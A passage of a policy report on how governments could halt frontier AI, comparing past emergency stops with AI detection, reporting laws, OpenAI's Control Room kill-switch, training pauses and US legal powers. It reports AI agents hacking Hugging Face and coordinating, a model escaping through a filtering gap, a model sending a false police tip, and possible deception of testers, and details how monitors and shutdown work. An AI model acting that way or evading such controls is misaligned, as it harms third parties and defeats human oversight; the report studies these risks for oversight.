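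Hesse had spent €1,090.84 on outside legal advice on 17 and 18 March. It later put the court costs and lawyers' fees for the lost cases at about €3 million in its answer to a parliamentary question by Schmitt, Gremmels and colleagues (*Gerichts- und Anwaltskosten aus den Biblis-Urteilen*). The state suggested that the federal government might have to pay. The federal government said it had never told the states to issue the orders and had only given them general help with the wording, according to the Bundestag's *Zur Rolle der Bundesregierung bei der vorübergehenden Abschaltung deutscher Alt-Atomkraftwerke*.

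### How the drilling moratorium fell and returned

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico, and oil gushed from the well for almost three months. President Obama gave Interior Secretary Ken Salazar 30 days to produce a report recommending new precautions. On 28 May, a day after releasing the report, Salazar suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells for six months. Officials wrote individually to the operators of 33 wells in progress. The report exempted BP's relief wells, which the company was drilling to stop the leak.

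Hornbeck Offshore Services, whose ships supported deepwater drilling, sued on 7 June, and Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium 15 days later. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2010), Feldman accepted that the law let the department suspend dangerous drilling, but wrote that Salazar had not justified stopping so much of it. The report discussed the risks of drilling below 1,000 feet, while the order began at 500. The report also did not analyze the danger at the 33 wells, although most of the rigs had passed an inspection since the explosion. Salazar also had apparently not considered suspending rigs individually until each met the new safety rules.

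The report also said that seven engineering experts had peer-reviewed its recommendations. Five of them had not agreed to the six-month moratorium, which was added after their final review. The claim of peer review did avoidable damage to the government's case, since the experts supported many of the safety measures.

Salazar announced the same day that he would issue a new order. On 12 July he replaced the moratorium with one of the same scope, supported by fuller reasons and more evidence. The district court later held the department in contempt and awarded Hornbeck about $530,000 in fees and costs, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 2013. Southwick (2013) wrote for the majority in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* that Feldman had blocked the first order only for "a procedural failure to explain", so the department was free to issue another. A dissenting judge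 warned that the ruling could encourage people to find ways around court orders.

The government could discourage drilling even while the injunction was in force. Six days after Feldman's ruling, an Interior official told companies that a second moratorium was coming, and an industry lawyer at the meeting took this as a signal not to spend money on restarting. Salazar lifted the second moratorium on 12 October, some weeks early. The case ended before any judge decided whether the law allowed a six-month stop to all such drilling.

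According to a legal study that Perez cites, the moratorium eliminated roughly 60,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast and cut deepwater permits by about 71 per cent. These effects are hard to separate from those of the spill itself. Some rigs also left the Gulf for other waters, an example of leakage.

### What the quick and lasting stops had in common

The FAA handled both the airspace closure and the MAX grounding. It was a specialist regulator with a standing power, and it dealt with pilots and airlines every day. But Germany and the Interior Department also had specialists and standing powers, so these were not enough on their own. Merkel's government acted without independent advice on the safety of the individual plants, and the drilling moratorium went further than the outside experts had endorsed. The deciding factor seems to have been whether the specialists' findings supported the order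 as written.

Feldman asked in the drilling case, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" Nine years later the FAA grounded every 737 MAX because two had crashed. All the MAX aircraft had nearly identical designs, so a fault in one was probably present in the others. The 33 wells, by contrast, belonged to different operators, and the government had not shown that they shared whatever had gone wrong on the Deepwater Horizon.

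But the airspace closure also stopped thousands of harmless flights, and nobody had to show that each one was dangerous. The closure was easier to justify because the emergency was still unfolding and most airlines could fly again within days. The bank holiday was similar, with a general closure for a week and then a separate decision about each bank. Governments can probably defend a broad stop on thin evidence if it is short and they use the time to decide which operators may resume. Germany and the Interior Department instead started with orders lasting months.

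Orders were easier to deliver when there were few operators, but not necessarily easier to justify. The German order covered eight reactors and Salazar's covered 33 wells, and both governments lost in court. Roosevelt closed thousands of banks, but a national network of regulators already knew where the banks were and could pass on instructions.

It also helps if everyone knows what a safe stop looks like. An aircraft is safe once it has landed and parked, but a reactor still needs cooling after operators shut it down. The Deepwater Horizon exploded while its crew was preparing to leave the well temporarily. Perez gives the example of an oil train parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013. Firefighters responding to a locomotive fire shut down the engine, which slowly released the air brakes, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. The Canadian government responded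 with new rules for securing parked trains.

### Which of these conditions frontier AI meets

Frontier AI's main advantage in an emergency stop is its small number of major operators. A government could contact every major developer in an afternoon, but not everyone who has a copy of an open-weight model.

No regulator has a role in AI comparable to the FAA's in aviation. The US government has specialists who test models, but the Commerce Secretary issued the June 2026 order, using a standing export-control power.

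Some AI activities have a known safe state. Engineers can save a training run's weights, stop the computers and resume later, which is safe as long as nobody steals the saved copy. An AI agent working in a customer's systems is harder to stop cleanly. As Perez notes, it may leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, which someone has to find and cancel individually.

Restart conditions are the weakest point. Anthropic's two models came back in stages, and only after the company and officials had negotiated the terms. For a specific flaw, such as a known way around a model's safeguards, a government could require a tested repair, as regulators did for the 737 MAX. If the concern were that a model was deceiving its developers, there might be no agreed repair to require, and the model might also deceive the people testing the fix.

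The scope of an order would also affect how well it stood up in court. An order against one model would resemble the MAX grounding, because every copy has the same weights and therefore the same flaws. An order halting the whole sector would be closer to the drilling moratorium, and each developer would ask why a fault in a rival's model justified stopping its own. The government could answer that companies train their models in similar ways, but it would need evidence that those shared methods caused the dangerous behaviour.

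All five stops followed a visible disaster or crisis. A government halting AI before an accident would be closer to Germany's position in 2011, when the reactor accident had happened in Japan. The government would have to show why it thought each developer's work was dangerous and give each company a chance to respond, even if only in an hour-long hearing.

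## Would a government learn of the danger in time?

A government would probably hear quickly about an AI danger that appeared in public, but it might hear late, or never, about one inside a developer's own systems. The disasters that led officials to stop aircraft, reactors and oil rigs were impossible to miss. AI developers train and use their newest models in private, and officials rely on the developers for most of what they know about that stage. Even when evidence gets out, people may disagree about whether it justifies a halt.

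### What governments can and cannot see

Officials can learn most about a model just before and after its release. Under the voluntary review set up in June, US government testers can examine a model before a company launches it. Once the model is public, anyone can study how it behaves. Companies also have to report some kinds of incident. But release tests don't cover a model that a company keeps for its own use or one that is still in training.

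The best outside look at such work so far came from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. From August to October 2026, it investigated whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The investigation took 11 weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR studied internal test scores and figures on computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

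Anthropic also had the right to remove non-public information from the published findings. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backs the writer Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company for that evidence.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Only officials with a specific need to know may read the summaries.

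However, the developer writes the summary and can leave out its own doubts. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In a confidential version, it gave a central estimate just short of double and called it "plausible" that the true figure was more than double, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators. An official who read only the public version would therefore have thought Anthropic was further from doubling its speed than it may have been.

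### How long two incidents went unrecognised

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. There had been a sign of trouble a few days earlier, when the agents overloaded one of OpenAI's internal services and caused an outage that prompted an internal investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

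The hacking took place between 9 and 13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026). *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face on 11 July and that the company shut them out two days later. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask about the attack, apparently unaware that its own agents were involved. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI discovered its involvement on 20 July and confirmed it publicly the next day.

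OpenAI took 11 days from the start of the hacking to recognise its own agents, and by then the attack had been over for a week. Its first account, in July, was also incomplete, describing a single system going astray. According to Perez, reports published on 26 August found that about 1,200 agents had been in contact with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. An official relying on the July account would have misunderstood the attack for five weeks.

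The second incident was much smaller but took longer to come to light. Also in July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police later called "unacceptable", according to press reports from October. Until Anthropic reported it, the police had the evidence but no way of knowing that an AI model had sent it.

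### Reporting deadlines in California, New York and the European Union

Stricter reporting deadlines would have done little to speed up either discovery, because a developer cannot report an incident it has not noticed. The last column below shows what each rule's deadline would have been if the rule had applied to the Hugging Face attack, counting from 20 July, when OpenAI learned of its role.

| Rule | Status | Deadline | Last day to report |
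|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days after discovery | 4 August |
| SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force | 24 hours | 21 July |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | 23 July |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | In force | "Without undue delay" | No fixed day |
| EU code of practice, serious cybersecurity breach | Voluntary | 5 days | 25 July |

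OpenAI went public on 21 July, early enough for all of them. But if a developer took 11 days to recognise an incident and then used the full 15 days that California allows for reporting, the state would learn of it 26 days after it began.

Developers may not have to report some serious events. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. The July attack injured nobody and started in a test, so OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report the attack to California. The EU law also focuses on harm that has already happened, such as deaths or damage to critical infrastructure, though the code of practice adds cybersecurity breaches.

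These laws are new, and the public has little evidence of how well they work. California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature its first annual report on critical safety incidents by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

### How fast frontier AI is improving

These delays matter more the faster AI progresses. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before.

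The estimate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores give figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. Lorica adds that most of the tests have clear answers, so the result may not apply to more complex work.

Someone watching only released models could have missed the acceleration. As Mowshowitz points out, those models are consistent with one jump in ability and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included.

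METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why this would mean a much larger change in how researchers work. Progress depends on training compute as well as better methods, so doubling the overall pace would require methods to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up in methods, which is four- to ninefold. Later discoveries are also harder to make, so Cotra estimates that the current increase in labour is closer to tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.

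Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI's share of the acceleration is below half. A company whose researchers became more productive would also give them more computing power to test their ideas, and some of the acceleration would come from that. This dispute makes little difference to how quickly a government must decide, because the models improve just as fast either way. It matters more for deciding what to halt, because if Tadepalli is right, limits on research compute would slow progress more than METR's figure implies.

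Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, said that AI was automating parts of the research at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, but that people remained involved and the whole process was not significantly faster. The next month the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true, since AI can do much of a laboratory's work while slower steps limit the overall pace. But an official who had read only one would have a very different impression of Google depending on which it was.

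METR's report also changed forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines a superhuman AI researcher as a system that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI, if it could have only one or the other. Previously, the author with the earliest forecast gave such a system a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the authors expect it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of an acceleration as large as METR's report implied at under 4 per cent. METR's report was the biggest single reason for the change, so the new forecast does not independently confirm it. But developments within a single quarter badly surprised a group that studies the question full-time,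 and a government relying on an annual review could be further behind.

### How much could change during a 30-day or 90-day decision?

One measure of a model's ability is the length of the software tasks it can complete, judged by how long they take a skilled person. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives two estimates of how long this length takes to double, 4 months and 4.5 months. Suppose the best model can do ten-hour tasks on the day of the alarm and the length doubles every four months. After *t* months, the best model could do tasks of 10 × 2^(*t*/4) hours. If progress ran twice as fast, the length would double every two months, and the best model could do tasks of 10 × 2^(*t*/2) hours.

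| Length of decision | Doubling every four months | Doubling every two months |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 12 hours | 14 hours |
| 90 days | 17 hours | 28 hours |

If officials took 90 days to decide at the faster pace, they would then face a model that could do tasks nearly three times as long as the model that alarmed them could. They might learn little about it from tests of the earlier model. They would have to decide within 45 days to keep the change as small as it would be over 90 days at the slower pace.

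The example probably exaggerates the difference, because the April estimates may already include some of the acceleration that METR measured later. Progress also comes in jumps when companies finish new models, so any one month might bring almost no progress or far more than the table suggests.

These figures apply to a training halt or a sector halt. A finished model's weights don't change while officials argue about an access halt, so delay mainly gives people more time to use or misuse the model.

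### Would the warning be clear enough to act on?

A warning shot is an incident that alerts the world to a danger without being a catastrophe. Some people expect one to persuade governments to act, and the response in July to a break-in by hundreds of AI agents partly supports them. Employees of frontier developers called for a slower pace within days of OpenAI's disclosure, and members of Congress introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" the same month. But the companies themselves chose the training pauses that followed, and no government ordered a halt.

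Others expect the evidence to be too ambiguous, and the same incident also supports their view. Most of the AI's 17,600 actions during the attack failed, and according to an analysis quoted by Fortune (2026), it only simulated every destructive command it sent to Hugging Face's cloud systems. One official could conclude that the AI was being careful, while another could worry that it recognised the danger and kept breaking in.

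An acceleration in research is even harder to treat as an emergency, because it happens gradually and injures nobody. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. A later company document put it at about 1.7, and METR put it at about 1.9. Officials had no obvious reason to act on any of these figures right away instead of waiting for the next estimate. Cotra considers METR's report much more important than the Hugging Face attack, but ministers would probably find the attack easier to explain to the public.

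Setting a threshold in advance helps only if people can agree when a company has crossed it. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, found it plausible that models from 15 July, almost four months earlier, had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. A subpoena might not have settled the matter sooner, since METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld had several plausible interpretations.

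Governments sometimes act on ambiguous evidence. In June, US officials restricted Anthropic's models within about a day on evidence that the company and outside experts disputed. But that alarm concerned a public product, and a powerful chief executive had raised it personally. A warning from inside a laboratory might not have such a powerful advocate.

A clear incident could also lead officials to halt the wrong activity. The July attack came from agents that OpenAI was testing internally, so withdrawing ChatGPT from the public would not have prevented it. If AI were dangerously accelerating research inside several companies, officials would probably need a sector halt.

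## How quickly can AI systems and training runs be switched off?

A developer with the right tools can stop one of its own training jobs in under a minute. Shutting down every copy of a model, or every large computing site in a country, would take much longer, and no government has tried it. How quickly a government can halt AI therefore depends on what it wants to stop and whether the developer helps.

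### From one account to a whole site's power

The table lists measures from mildest to harshest. The time for switching off a public service comes from Anthropic's withdrawal of its models in June, and the time for stopping a training job comes from OpenAI's experience with its own training runs. The other times are estimates.

| Stopping point | Who can act | Likely time | What continues | Main damage |
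|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some user accounts | Developer or cloud company | Minutes | Other people's use, all training | Harmless users lose access by mistake |
| A model's public service | Developer and its cloud partners | Hours | Use inside the company, all training | Customers lose a tool they rely on |
| All running copies | Everyone who holds the weights | Hours to days | Training of other models | Safety tests on the model stop too |
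| A training job | Developer | Under a minute to a few hours | Public services, other jobs | Work done since the last save |
| A computing cluster | Cloud company or site operator | Minutes to hours | Work on other clusters | Unrelated jobs on the same machines stop |
| A site's power | Site operator or electricity supplier | Minutes to hours, depending on backup power | Work at other sites | Everything at the site stops, and some files or equipment may suffer |

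A developer can stop a few known users by closing their accounts, though a determined user can open another. Closing the public service stops all public users, but the developer's own staff can still use the model. To stop all running copies, the developer also has to shut down internal tests, agents in the middle of long tasks, and copies on its partners' machines. It cannot recall weights it has published.

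Harsher measures, such as disconnecting a cluster or cutting a site's power, are not faster. They make most sense when a developer refuses to cooperate or has lost control of its own systems.

### How OpenAI stops a job within 35 seconds

OpenAI's Control Room stops a research job by blocking the job's model from producing any more output. This halts reinforcement learning, because the model must keep producing attempts for the grader to score.

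A separate monitoring system examines the reasoning and actions of models in training. When it flags a job to be stopped, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room, OpenAI's control system. The next time the job requests output, the software running the model finds that the job no longer has permission and rejects the request. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes the delay of up to 35 seconds in stopping a job to a cache, a temporary store of recent permissions that takes time to update. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

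If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until Control Room is working again. A model therefore could not keep itself running by disabling the off-switch. But one fault could also interrupt all of OpenAI's frontier research, which Control Room already covers. OpenAI is extending Control Room to other research jobs and has separate ways of taking down its public services.

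Refusing output would probably not stop pre-training, in which a program trains the model on existing text. Engineers would have to cancel that job in the usual way. The system also does not reverse anything an agent has already done, or affect a stolen copy running on someone else's computers.

OpenAI announced Control Room in November, about seven weeks after its automatic stop failed during the escape of 20 September. In that incident, the alert, human response and manual shutdown took about 2 hours 48 minutes. With a 35-second stop, they would have taken about 19 minutes, including the 18 minutes before anyone acted. An even faster switch would save very little time, so further improvement has to come from better monitoring. Monitoring is expensive, and OpenAI estimates that its own adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the model use it covers.

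### What OpenAI's voluntary pauses covered

OpenAI has stopped different parts of its research on three occasions since July.

| Pause | What OpenAI stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face attack in July | Frontier models in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access | Research jobs without those abilities |
| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Smaller training runs and tests |
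| 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | ChatGPT and the public programming interface |

OpenAI made these decisions under its own rules. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees them.

In the framework, OpenAI also promised to "halt further development" of any model that reached the Critical level of risk until the company had specified adequate safeguards. A model is Critical for hacking if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) notes that this commitment was voluntary. On 7 August OpenAI concluded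 that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause announced later that month as the company's first in response to safety concerns.

Even then, OpenAI kept some Astra training and tests running under its strictest security rules. This may have been consistent with the promise, but OpenAI itself judged both whether Astra had crossed the threshold and whether the new safeguards were good enough. A government using the same threshold would need a way to check both judgements.

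Other developers did not stop at the same time. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic thought its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. 北京商报 reported that Anthropic later suspended non-essential training and froze the settings of some of its training environments. If a danger came from methods that all the laboratories shared, pauses by one company at a time would leave much of that danger in place.

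The September pause was also hard to see from outside. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported it as a decision made on 25 September, but OpenAI's later account dates the start to 20 September. The company had apparently stopped its most important research for five days without the public knowing, and a quiet restart would be just as hard to notice. The White House was not pressing OpenAI to keep the pause going, since President Trump told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI said it expected to pause again as new problems emerged.

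### What a halted training run loses

Stopping a training run loses little work because the software regularly saves its progress. Each saved copy, or checkpoint, contains the model's weights and the other data needed to resume from that point. Developers make checkpoints mainly because some hardware is bound to fail during a long run on thousands of chips.

Suppose a training run is planned to last 100 days, or 2,400 hours, and saves a checkpoint every hour. A sudden stop would lose at most an hour of work, about 0.04 per cent of the total. With a few minutes' warning, engineers could save a new checkpoint and lose almost nothing. Delay is the larger loss, since expensive chips may sit idle and a rival may move ahead. OpenAI said its security work after the Hugging Face attack had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

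A training halt is easier to justify on weak evidence than most stops in other industries, because a false alarm does little permanent harm. But a developer can restart a halted run quickly and in secret. Each checkpoint is also a working model, so an effective order would have to forbid staff from using it for research or continuing to train it at another site.

A halt sets a developer back much further if the problem lies in the model's weights. The model that escaped on 20 September contacted an outside chatbot through a gap it had found in the filtering of internet address requests, although its training already penalised such escapes, according to 北京商报. OpenAI decided not to resume that run from a checkpoint. It planned a new one with more work on alignment, TechSpot reported. A developer in this position loses the whole run, so it has a strong reason to argue that the existing model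 is safe enough to keep.

### How many sites a US training halt would have to reach

If developers cooperated, officials might need to contact only a handful of companies, whose engineers can remotely cancel computing jobs at distant data centers. If a developer refused, or if officials wanted to confirm that the jobs had stopped, they would have to reach the data centers.

The best public data on large data centres comes from the research group Epoch AI, which finds them through satellite images, building permits and company announcements. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle first in November, with computing equipment that can draw about 1,037 megawatts, compared with the city of San Diego's average use of about 800. Colossus 2 follows with 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene with 824. Epoch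 AI expects about four in five of these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

In August, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia. Most are in the United States, so a US halt on the largest training runs would have to reach roughly 40 to 70 sites, or somewhat fewer if officials ignored those still under construction. Epoch AI says a single site can consist of several buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart.

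Seventy sites is a manageable number to inspect. A government would need 420 people, plus cover for days off, to keep two inspectors at each site around the clock in three daily shifts. It would be harder to find that many people who could tell what the chips were doing.

Officials would also need to know whom to contact at each site. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. Officials could order Anthropic to stop its jobs there, but they would have to order someone else to cut the power.

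*Largest AI Data Center*, another Epoch AI analysis, estimates that the sites in this count held only 26 per cent of global AI computing capacity in March 2026, the equivalent of 5.2 million Nvidia H100 chips out of 20.2 million. Epoch AI looked for the biggest sites first, so it has probably missed few that are larger than those on its list.

The other 15 million chips would fill 150 sites of 100,000 each, or 1,500 sites of 10,000. Both figures are worldwide, and real sites vary in size. The number of sites depends heavily on the threshold, since Barnett estimates that frontier training may take anywhere from 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Halting only the largest runs might require inspecting a few dozen sites in the United States, while a halt that also covered post-training and research experiments could require inspecting hundreds. The longer the halt lasted, the more small sites would matter,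 because training methods would improve.

### Which tools for a wider halt already exist

Barnett and colleagues list 35 technical measures that a government might use to halt or restrict AI, and grade how ready each one is. By their count, 15 face no technological obstacle, 12 need significant work and 8 have no working prototype. The table gives examples of the most and least ready.

| Purpose | No technological obstacle | No working prototype |
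|---|---|---|
| Finding chips | Tracking shipments, inspecting data centres | Chips that securely report their own location |
| Limiting chip production | Spotting new chip factories, shutting factories down | Confirming that new chips contain built-in controls |
| Controlling computing | Restrictions at the data centre, such as chip kill-switches | Reliable monitoring by software, control of personal computers |
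| Watching developers | Required reports, outside tests, whistleblower channels | AI systems that audit developers |
| Preventing the spread of models | Limiting access, limiting the release of weights | Models that run only on certain hardware |
| Slowing research | Tracking key researchers, telling models not to do AI research | None listed |

These grades date from July 2025, and the ideas are described as preliminary on the paper's web page. The grades also cover only technology. Espionage and tracking researchers both get the highest grade, though a democracy might find either much harder to accept than an unfinished chip design.

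Judging by the grades, a government could probably shut down all the chips at a site sooner than it could stop only the dangerous jobs. Inspectors can already count chips and watch operators turn them off. To keep chips running for hospitals or safety research, officials would need to know what each job was doing, and the tools for that are less mature. In the first days of an emergency, they might therefore have to stop useful and dangerous work alike, then let jobs resume as they checked them.

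Barnett and colleagues separately list measures for an AI system already out of control. Investigators would first find the machines it was running on, perhaps through their internet addresses. Cloud companies, online banks and freelance work websites could check customers' identities more strictly, making it harder for the system to rent computers or earn money. If it had spread to personal computers, the remaining options include shutting down parts of the electricity grid or using weapons that disable electronics with a pulse of energy. The researchers offer these only as subjects for further study, and both would do enormous damage to everyone else.

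### Why nobody stopped most harmful AI incidents

Someone must also be willing and authorised to use these tools. Perez found no stop in about 80 per cent of the AI incidents in the final analysis. Perez started with about 1,400 cases and finalised the coding rules before two language models from different laboratories applied them.

In the incidents involving AI agents, the problem was mostly a lack of technical means, so a tool like Control Room addresses the right weakness. It would do little about a fraud campaign that used a public model, because the developer can already close the account but may have no duty to do so.

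The 80 per cent figure probably exaggerates how rarely people intervene. Incidents enter such a study because they caused harm, so it is likely to miss stops that came early enough to prevent any harm. The two language models that coded the incidents may have learned from much of the same text and may therefore make the same mistakes, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between two unrelated experts. They also had to judge whether someone could have stopped each system, which often meant guessing about events that never happened. Fixing the rules beforehand kept Perez from adjusting them to suit the results, but it could not remove these problems.

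The study also counts incidents but doesn't show how fast a determined government could act. Its most useful finding for an emergency is that different kinds of harm need different remedies. For AI agents, Perez proposes a duty to maintain the means of stopping them at each point where someone could do so.

### What an abrupt stop can break

When Anthropic withdrew its models in June, the people who lost access to Mythos included cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers who were using it to protect their systems. OpenAI, which sells such tools and so has an interest in promoting them, argues in its proposals for cyber-defenders that AI can find flaws, detect intrusions and respond to attacks on a previously impossible scale. It calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders may have the advantage. An access halt would take these tools away from law-abiding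 defenders but leave attackers with any models they had stolen or downloaded. If the emergency were a wave of AI-assisted hacking, the halt could make it worse.

Switching off an AI system could disrupt hospitals and utilities that rely on it. If a hospital suddenly lost a model that identifies the most urgent scans, doctors could sort the scans themselves only if enough of them were on duty. A utility that lets an AI agent adjust its equipment might have less time to respond. An agent that stopped halfway through a sequence of changes could leave some machines on the new settings and others on the old ones, and engineers would have to work out what it had done before they could safely intervene.

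Preparation would prevent much of this harm. A developer could switch customers to an older model instead of cutting them off, if the older model did not share the dangerous fault. Operators could practise working without AI and keep records of what their agents were doing. Perez recommends fallbacks that do not depend on AI, and Barnett and colleagues want automatic circuit breakers in power grids and financial markets to stop one failure from spreading.

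Control Room blocks everything when it breaks, a design that suits research better than public services. A fault would interrupt experiments at OpenAI, but in a public service it could simultaneously cut off every hospital using the model. Hospitals would need a backup that did not depend on the same system.

Officials could also exempt essential users, as the Commerce Department eventually did when it let named organisations use Mythos again. They would have to prepare a list of these users before a crisis, because nobody could assemble a reliable one in an afternoon. An exemption makes sense if officials fear that members of the public will misuse a model, but if they think the model itself might act against its users, an exemption would leave it running in hospitals and power companies, where it could do the most harm.

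## Which powers to halt AI does the US government already have?

A developer may be able to stop a training run in under a minute, but officials need a legal power to make it do so. The US government can cut foreigners off from an American AI model within hours, but no federal law plainly lets it order an American company to stop training a model inside the United States. Officials would have to apply a law that Congress wrote for exports, military supplies, foreign threats or radio signals, and a judge might not accept that use.

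### The Export Control Reform Act of 2018

Under the Export Control Reform Act, the Commerce Department can require a licence before anyone sends sensitive goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Its control list has more than 3,000 items, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. Adding an item requires a new rule, which can take months. The department can act much faster by sending a company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company at once. In August 2022 it used one to restrict Nvidia's sales of certain chips to China and Russia.

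These letters usually concern particular foreign buyers who may have links to weapons programmes, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic instead covered every foreign national in the world. Lawyers also dispute whether using a model over the internet is an export.

Export controls could slow a training run by keeping foreign employees away from the weights, but they probably could not stop it. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, warns that this might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The government could end foreign access across the industry by sending letters to every developer, but the letters could not stop research by Americans. The rules also generally exempt software that a company has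 already published, so they do little to restrict an open-weight model after its release.

### The Defense Production Act of 1950

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other work and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. Title VII lets officials demand information from companies and approve voluntary agreements between competitors.

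The Institute for Law & AI describes two ways of using Title I of the Defense Production Act against dangerous AI work. Officials could allocate scarce chips only to companies that met safety conditions, or order companies that did not meet them to prioritize safer work. The institute says this would be a more aggressive use of the law than any before. No president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War.

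The main difficulty is that Congress wrote the Act to deal with shortages. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a president must find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise get enough without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Chips might well meet that test if the government needed to use them, but they would not if it only wanted to leave them idle.

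Title I is therefore better suited to redirection. During a wave of AI-assisted hacking, the government could buy computing time to repair software and give its order priority. If the order filled a data centre, it would also displace any training there. Renting 100,000 chips for 30 days would cost about $144 million, assuming a price of $2 per chip per hour. The owner would be paid, so it would have less reason to sue. But under the Commerce Department's rules, a company can refuse an order for a service it doesn't supply, so this method would work better against a cloud company than against a developer that keeps all its chips for itself.

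The rules normally give a company days to accept or reject a priority order, but after a disaster officials can shorten this to six hours. Allocating chips across the industry would presumably take weeks, because officials would first have to learn who had them.

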